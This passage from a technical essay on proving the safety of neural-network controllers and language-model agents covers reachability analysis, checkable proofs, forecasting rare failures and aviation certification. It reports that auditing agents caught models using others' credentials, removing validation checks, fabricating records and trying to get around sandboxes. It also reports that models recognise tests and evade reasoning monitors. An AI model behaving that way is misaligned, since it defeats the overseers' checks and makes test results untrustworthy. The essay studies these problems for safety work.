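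Defenders of the programme reply that their claim is less ambitious than the one being criticised. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a fixed time. None of these requires a simulation of the human body. A world model can also be deliberately pessimistic, like the over-approximations in reachability analysis, so it has to include every possible outcome but doesn't have to predict which one will happen.

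That reply is convincing for the narrow properties. Comparing a DNA order with a list is a finite computation, and a proof about it is feasible. But a synthesiser that passes the check can still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, and a pessimistic model of human society would probably have to treat nearly every action as potentially catastrophic. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether narrow rules can block enough of the danger. They might block the theft of model weights or orders for dangerous DNA, but they are much less promising against persuasion and bad advice.

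### Why language models lack a usable state space

Developers train language models on text and then use reinforcement learning to make them better at conversation and tasks such as writing software. A language-model agent is therefore a policy acting in an environment. The state includes all the text the agent has received and produced, along with the files, websites, accounts and people it can affect.

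The possible text inputs alone are too numerous to check with a grid. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Reachability analysis can handle a pendulum's infinitely many states because nearby states behave similarly, so one box can represent a whole group of them. Texts have no comparable notion of nearness. Adding "not" to an instruction adds only one token but reverses the meaning, while two long documents with no sentence in common may call for the same action.

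The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier can draw a box around those numbers, as some verification benchmarks for sentence classifiers do. But nearly all the points in such a box correspond to no text, and the box may not contain a rephrased version of the same sentence. Modern language models are also far too large to verify this way. They have billions of parameters, and verification is already difficult for image transformers with fewer than 100,000.

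The closed-loop equation s' = T(s, π(s)) also requires a formula for T, which nobody has. It would have to predict what a user types next or what an unfamiliar website returns. A pessimistic model that allowed every possible reply would be sound, but it would include replies that persuade the agent to do almost anything. Checking a barrier function's one-step condition requires the same T. A barrier function also requires an unsafe set, and engineers don't have one for harm in general.

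### Estimating failures too rare to see

This leaves testing as the main source of evidence. OpenAI accepts that it can't put a model in every possible situation and relies on three substitutes: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of real use, and other AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Each has a counterpart in robot testing. The fixed tests resemble random trials, except that people choose the tasks, so the 3/n bound applies only to tasks from the same source. The agents' search resembles adaptive stress testing, which finds failures without measuring how common they are. These agents change the task and the environment in response to what the model does, and have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks and fabricated records to replace lost ones.

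Tests of single answers, like step-wise verification, can miss failures that develop over several steps. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that a model may handle a user's first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth, because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually. It also notes that results can change with the format of the questions, and recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty with their scores.

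A company whose model answers a billion requests needs to know about failures too rare to appear in a few thousand tests. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to extrapolate to such failures from smaller tests. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so a tester can compute the chance that a prompt leads to a particular harmful text without waiting for the model to produce it. The tester records the highest chance among the prompts and studies how it rises as the number of prompts grows.

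Suppose the highest chance of any one prompt producing the harmful text is 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−6 among 1,000, so that a tenfold increase in prompts cuts the size of the exponent by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the highest chance among a million prompts will be about 10^−2.5, or 0.3%. The tester should then expect some user to have a real chance of getting the harmful text, even though the tester has never seen it. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

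This approach learns more from each test than counting failures does, but it provides a forecast instead of a guarantee. The forecast is reliable only if the most dangerous prompts follow the same trend as the less dangerous ones. One unusual group of prompts, such as those using a newly discovered trick for bypassing safeguards, could make it wrong.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. A pendulum controller cannot tell the two apart unless its inputs differ, but a language model can notice signs of a test, such as an invented company name, a suspiciously convenient file or an obstacle that seems designed to tempt it.

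A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of those, and that the rest are representative of real use. Only the unrecognised tests then provide evidence, so after n tests without a failure the 95% upper limit is about

3 / ((1 − r) · n)

With 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and about 10% if it recognises 99%. Running more tests can compensate for this if r, the fraction of tests the model recognises, is known and below 1, but not if the model recognises every test or the testers have no idea what r is.

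Recent models seem to recognise more tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that in some tests the new model is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These monitors are one of the main ways to notice that a model suspects it is being tested.

Anthropic also looks inside the network for signs that the model treats the situation as a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the extent of this awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness shaped something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to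 36% for three earlier models. These figures depend on the tools and the judge, and they don't give the value of r in the formula, because awareness can change a choice without making it safer. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

In an OpenAI study of whether models respect warnings, models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test might be for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such a test can rank two models correctly while giving the wrong failure rate for both.

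OpenAI tries to make tests harder to recognise by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and letting a new model continue them. When the new model uses a tool, such as a program that searches files, a second language model makes up the response, using a record of the original session. The second model is another simulator, and it can be inaccurate. A response that is inconsistent with the rest of the session can change what the new model does next and reveal that the session isn't real. Monitoring the model in actual use avoids the need for a simulator, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors can miss them.

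### An outside review of a safety case

In place of a proof, developers currently offer arguments like the one in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that pursues goals the developer didn't intend, argues that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from less pervasive kinds. It supports these claims with experience from earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, an assessment of the current models and an account of the monitoring.

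Several kinds of evidence are better than one only if they can fail independently. A model that recognises tests could look safe in the current assessment, and its predecessors could have looked safe for the same reason. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

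The distinction matters for the next model because a conclusion that rests on limited capability stops holding as capability grows, even if the new model passes all the same tests. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

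### Cheap proofs about software

Two days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that Claude had formally proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with Theorem, a verification company. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts the project with the seL4 operating system kernel, which took experts 20 person-years to verify.

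The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Claude turned the project's existing tests into mathematical statements, such as that no input up to a certain size makes the test program crash with a memory error. It then wrote proofs about the compiled machine code. When a proof failed because of a real bug, Claude could fix the bug and prove the corrected version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it.

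A separate program called Rocq checked every proof, so nobody has to trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for language models, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The guarantees cover only the stated properties and inputs, for single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment, as РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

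A proof of this kind applies to a program's instructions, but a neural policy's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. The code that runs a network multiplies numbers, adds them and replaces negative results with zero. Claude could prove that this code never reads outside its permitted memory, and the proof would hold for any weights of the right size. Whether the verified program balances a pole or knocks it over would still depend on the weights.

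Proving that a particular set of weights is safe is a different task, and it remains hard even with better proof-writing. Checking that no input in a box leads a ReLU network to a forbidden action is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some safe networks have no proof whose length grows only polynomially with the network, so even the most capable prover couldn't write a short one. Practical policies may be easier, as the collision-avoidance networks turned out to be, but engineers would still need a model of the environment and a specification. The software project took its specifications from existing tests and its model from the processor's rules.

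This result supports part of each side's case in the dispute over guaranteed safe AI. Proofs that once took years of expert work have become much easier to produce, as the programme's defenders hoped. But the sceptics had mostly expected AI to help with proofs. They thought the main difficulty was modelling the world and defining harm, which the software project did not attempt.

Software proofs that are easy to produce can still protect the software around a neural policy. Engineers could verify the code of neural network verifiers, some of which have declared unsafe networks safe in competitions. They could also prove that a deployed program adds numbers in the order that a verifier assumed, or verify a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and connections. OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models trying to get around such restrictions, and a proof that the sandbox enforces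 them would apply whatever the model's weights are. The proof wouldn't stop an agent from using a colleague's password to do something that the sandbox permits.

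## What must a deterministic and interpretable method provide?

Nasir and Zenati ask for guarantees that are deterministic, interpretable and formal. An engineer who wants to know whether a method meets that standard needs a more exact version of it, such as these six requirements:

1. The claim covers every state in a stated region.
2. It spells out its assumptions about the dynamics and the disturbances.
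3. It concerns the closed loop over a named horizon.
4. A small program, independent of the one that found the result, can check it.
5. A person can read the output and knows how far it may differ from the truth.
6. Engineers know in advance how fast the computation grows with the number of state variables.

Let X₀ be the region of starting states, W the set of permitted disturbances, U the unsafe set and H the horizon. A safety claim then has this form:

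for every s₀ in X₀, all w₀, w₁, … in W and every k ≤ H, the state s_k is outside U, where s_{k+1} = T(s_k, π(s_k), w_k)

The simplified pendulum's barrier function supports a claim of this kind. The policy u = −20θ − 6ω keeps the lean below 0.2 forever from every start within 0.01 of zero, with any velocity error up to 0.046 at each step. Nobody could prove or refute the claim "the policy is robust", because it doesn't specify the starting states, the size of the errors, the limit on the lean or the length of time.

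### From grid points to a region

Many methods compute something at the points of a grid, but a claim about a region must also hold between them. Suppose F(s) is the pole's greatest lean in a run that starts at s, and that F changes by at most L times any change in s. The grid points lie at the centres of cells with sides of length h. The states furthest from a centre are the cell's corners, which are h/2 away along each of the d axes, so their distance is √(d·(h/2)²) = h√d/2. Therefore

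true maximum of F ≤ maximum on the grid + L·h·√d/2

Nasir and Zenati's pendulum certificate concerns a circle of radius 1.60, which fits in a square of side 3.2. At a spacing of 0.01, the square has 320² = 102,400 cells, and the correction is about 0.007L. A computer can easily run the policy from that many states. With eight state variables, as in the lunar lander, the same spacing gives 320^8, or about 10^20, cells. Running the policy once from each would take about 3,500 years at a billion runs per second. The correction also doubles to 0.014L. Halving the spacing would offset this but multiply the number of cells by 256.

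The formula needs a valid L. An estimate from sampled runs may be too low, so relying on one brings back the statistical assumptions the method was meant to avoid. A valid L can also be very large, because it has to cover the most sensitive state in the region and tends to grow with the horizon.

The steering robot, whose sideways position follows x' = x + 0.5 tanh(4x), illustrates the problem. The obstacle extends one metre to each side of the line x = 0, and small differences between starts can grow up to 81-fold before the robot reaches it, so L is 81. In the cell of starts between 9 and 11 centimetres from the line, a run from the centre ends 1.70 metres from the line. The other starts are at most a centimetre from the centre, so their runs could end up to 0.81 metres closer to the line, only 0.89 metres from it. That is within the obstacle, so this calculation can't rule out a collision.

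Bounding each cell separately gives a better result. Under this update, a larger x always gives a larger x', so a computer only has to follow the two ends of the cell. Those ends finish 1.65 and 1.74 metres from the line, which proves that every start in between misses the obstacle. Samari and colleagues list such structural properties, including monotonicity, as a basis for guarantees separate from sampling and Lipschitz constants.

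Neural policies are rarely monotone, so a verifier bounds the network's output in each cell with intervals or linear functions, as in reachability analysis. These bounds replace the global Lipschitz constant L and are loose only in cells where the policy changes quickly.

The same calculation produces a map with a known maximum error. If we divide the starts within a metre of the line into 200 cells, each a centimetre wide, all starts in 194 cells provably miss the obstacle, all starts in 4 provably hit it, and the other 2 cells contain both outcomes. The map can therefore be wrong about at most 1% of the starts, and an engineer can see which ones. Using cells a millimetre wide reduces the undecided share to 0.1%.

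### Proofs that a small program can check

Neural network verifiers are large programs built for speed, and in competitions some have reported unsafe networks as safe. Proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can write out a proof of each result for a much simpler program to check.

If the network is unsafe, the evidence is a single input that anyone can run. If it is safe, the proof has to cover every case that the verifier considered. The earlier branch-and-bound example had inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

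y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The verifier had to show that y stays below 2.5. When the first unit is on and the second is off, y = x₁ + x₂. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 each by 1 and adding them gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the assumption that y ≥ 2.5. When both units are on, y = 2x₁, and multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives the same contradiction. The proof consists of the tree of cases and a short list of multipliers for each final case.

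By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. A verifier may have to search for them, but a checker only has to multiply and add. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking one list of multipliers takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers. But a proof needs one list for each final case, and there may be exponentially many cases.

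*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proofs of this type for Marabou, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues developed. Besides the tree and the multipliers, these proofs contain lemmas, which are tighter limits on individual units that the verifier derived during its search. Many of the lemmas are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. They also use the slack in a contradiction to delete more lemmas. For example, if a contradiction holds by 0.5 and a lemma contributes only 0.2 to it, the proof works without that lemma.

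For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, this reduced the average proof from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000, and the checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification itself took 11% longer. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, checking had taken 1,633 seconds, longer than the 1,278 seconds needed to find the result. The checking time fell to 266 seconds.

With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version ran out on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. Deleting unused lemmas, without the slack step, prevented these failures and raised the number of properties proved from 82 to 107, but 29 problems still reached the five-hour time limit. By contrast, α,β-CROWN needed at most 116 seconds for any ACAS Xu problem in the 2025 competition. The hardware and the exact sets of problems differed, but producing a checkable proof clearly takes far more computation than producing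 a verdict alone.

The checker also has to be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents Imarabou, an alternative written in a language with a built-in theorem prover. Imarabou walks through the tree, confirms that each split covers both the on and the off case, checks the lemmas and looks for a contradiction at every leaf. The theorem prover has confirmed the central step, that valid multipliers rule out any solution. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) reports that an earlier version used exact arithmetic and ran somewhat more slowly than Marabou's C++ checker.

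Even a correct check can apply to the wrong network. Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to another format for verification, and the conversion may change how the network handles the edges of an image or the order of its inputs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once in Lean, the proof-checking language, and using that definition to train, run and verify it. Outside verifiers can supply bounds, but Lean accepts them only after checking them against the shared definition. The proof does not cover the code for graphics processors, which TorchLean marks as an assumption.

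All these proofs cover a single pass through a network. One way to extend them to the closed loop is to check a barrier function's one-step condition, since induction covers the later steps. Isac and colleagues' tests included 12 networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems. The required property holds for six, and Marabou produced proofs for five but ran out of memory on the sixth. After minimisation, these proofs took an average of 2.6 seconds to check.

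A safety argument must still connect the checked condition to the physical system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) makes this connection in general-purpose theorem provers, but it leaves importing the verifier's own proof to future work. For now, the argument assumes that the verifier's result is correct.

### Guarantees in a random environment

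When wind or faulty motors make the environment random, engineers can prove either a worst-case claim, which covers every disturbance in a bounded set, or an upper bound on the probability of failure. Only the worst-case claim is strictly deterministic, but probability bounds can also be computed without sampling, as Bacci and Parker's are.

A worst-case claim is useless if every controller fails under some possible disturbance. Take the system s' = 0.8s + w again, with all states beyond 1 unsafe. It is safe forever if w stays between −0.1 and 0.1. But if w follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, it has no upper limit, so from any state some value of w pushes the system past 1. A worst-case verifier would reject every controller, however good.

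Engineers might restrict the claim to disturbances of magnitude at most 0.2. Under this assumption the system is safe, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1. But the magnitude of w exceeds 0.2 at 4.6% of steps, so a run of 50 steps has only a 10% chance of meeting the assumption throughout. The restricted claim therefore guarantees only that the system fails in at most 90% of runs.

Computing the probability directly gives a much better answer. The disturbances partly cancel and the factor 0.8 shrinks earlier ones, so the standard deviation of s never exceeds 1/6, and the unsafe states are at least six standard deviations from zero. Adding up the chances of being unsafe at each of the 50 steps shows that the probability of failure is less than two in ten million for any starting state within 0.3 of zero.

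That calculation assumes that the distribution is exactly right and that successive disturbances are independent. Engineers can relax the first assumption by giving each probability a range. Samari and colleagues describe finite models with such ranges, called interval Markov decision processes. A verifier can search the ranges for the worst values. If the earlier pendulum's unreliable motor misfires with a probability between 20% and 30% per step, the failure probability is at most 0.81%. This is a worst case over probabilities rather than individual misfires. If an opponent can choose every disturbance, only the ordinary worst case is appropriate.

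Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a provable statistical guarantee is the most that learned components can realistically achieve. They reason that the environment is open and changing, that formal verification cannot handle large networks, and that failures are so easy to find that a perfect model is unlikely to exist. This argument is persuasive for a network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can define the correct output for every image. It is much less persuasive for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, since verifiers can already prove or disprove properties for all input values within stated ranges.

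### What aviation certification asks for

The main European and American efforts have not yet produced a final standard for certifying reinforcement learning in aircraft. For ordinary aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements and test it. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound, and describe and justify every assumption. These conditions closely match what an exact claim with stated assumptions requires. DO-333 still requires testing, because a proof about the code can't show that the real hardware runs it correctly.

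Neural networks don't fit this scheme well. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, explains that engineers can't directly trace a network's internal design to the functions it must perform. The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before deployment. It will also exclude systems whose failure would be more serious than "major", the middle of aviation's five severity classes. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue.

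The committee had planned to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also gives a target date of 30 June 2027 for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act and covers supervised and unsupervised learning; reinforcement learning is to follow later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In June, EASA (2026) released new draft technical guidance that does cover reinforcement learning, as well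 as systems that operate with no human present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it expects developers to show that a system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, including in abnormal and edge-case conditions, and to link this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. The declared domain plays the same role as the region and assumptions in a formal claim. But EASA accepts tests as evidence and doesn't ask for a proof that covers every state. It also asks for measures that a proof can't provide, for example monitoring after deployment and a workable way for people to take over. Its idea of explainability is broader than a map of behaviour, since users, organisations and authorities may each need different information about the system's limits.

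EASA says that a development tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This favours methods that produce checkable proofs, because engineers could use a fast verifier without certifying its code, as long as a trusted checker confirmed each proof.

### Where the requirements conflict

The table compares the main families of methods. "Exponential" refers to growth with the number of state variables or network units. It describes the worst case, except for methods that use a full grid.

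| Method | Covers every state in a region | Main assumption | Closed loop and horizon | Independent check | Readable output | Growth of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test runs | No | Tests resemble use | Yes, for the length of the runs | Others can repeat the runs | Failure rate, recorded failures | Number of runs doesn't grow |
| Verifiers for single decisions | Yes | Correct input region | No | Yes, for tools that produce proofs | Verdict or counterexample | Exponential |
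| Maps of single decisions, such as PREMAP's | Yes, with an inner or outer map | Correct input region | No | Possible, one region at a time | List of regions | Exponential |
| Reachability analysis | Yes | Known dynamics, bounded disturbances | Yes, fixed horizon | No common proof format | Sets of states over time | Exponential if the starting set needs splitting |
| Hamilton–Jacobi values on a grid | Only with a bound between grid points | Known dynamics, bounded disturbances | Yes, usually fixed horizon | No common proof format | Map in two or three dimensions | Exponential |
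| Barrier functions | Yes | Known dynamics, bounded disturbances | Yes, no time limit | Yes, for some one-step conditions | Boundary of one safe region | Exponential |
| Probabilistic model checking | Yes | Known probabilities or ranges | Yes, fixed or unlimited | No common proof format | Failure probability by start | Exponential |
| Maps of trajectory separation | No, grid points only | Accurate simulator | Yes, fixed horizon | Others can repeat the runs | Picture in two dimensions, no error bound | Exponential |

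No row meets every requirement. The individual tools compared in the survey by Marzari and colleagues have a similar gap. Only one of the three multi-step methods also lists the unsafe regions, and its guarantee is probabilistic. The aircraft study by Clavière and colleagues comes closer to meeting the requirements. Its boxes form a map of starting positions from which the closed loop is provably safe, and the reported undecided share bounds the map's error. But anyone who uses the map must either trust the 12 days of reachability analysis behind it or repeat them.

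Some conflicts between these requirements are hard to avoid. Covering every state of a complicated system takes many small cells, but a person can read only a few regions, and merging cells either leaves out safe states or leaves more of them undecided. Producing a proof that a small program can check takes extra memory and time, so the verifier can handle only smaller networks. Reachability analysis becomes looser over longer horizons, and a barrier function avoids this only if someone can find one.

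Choosing the disturbance set W involves a similar trade-off. A larger W makes the assumption more believable, but the verifier may then reject every policy, as it did with normally distributed disturbances.
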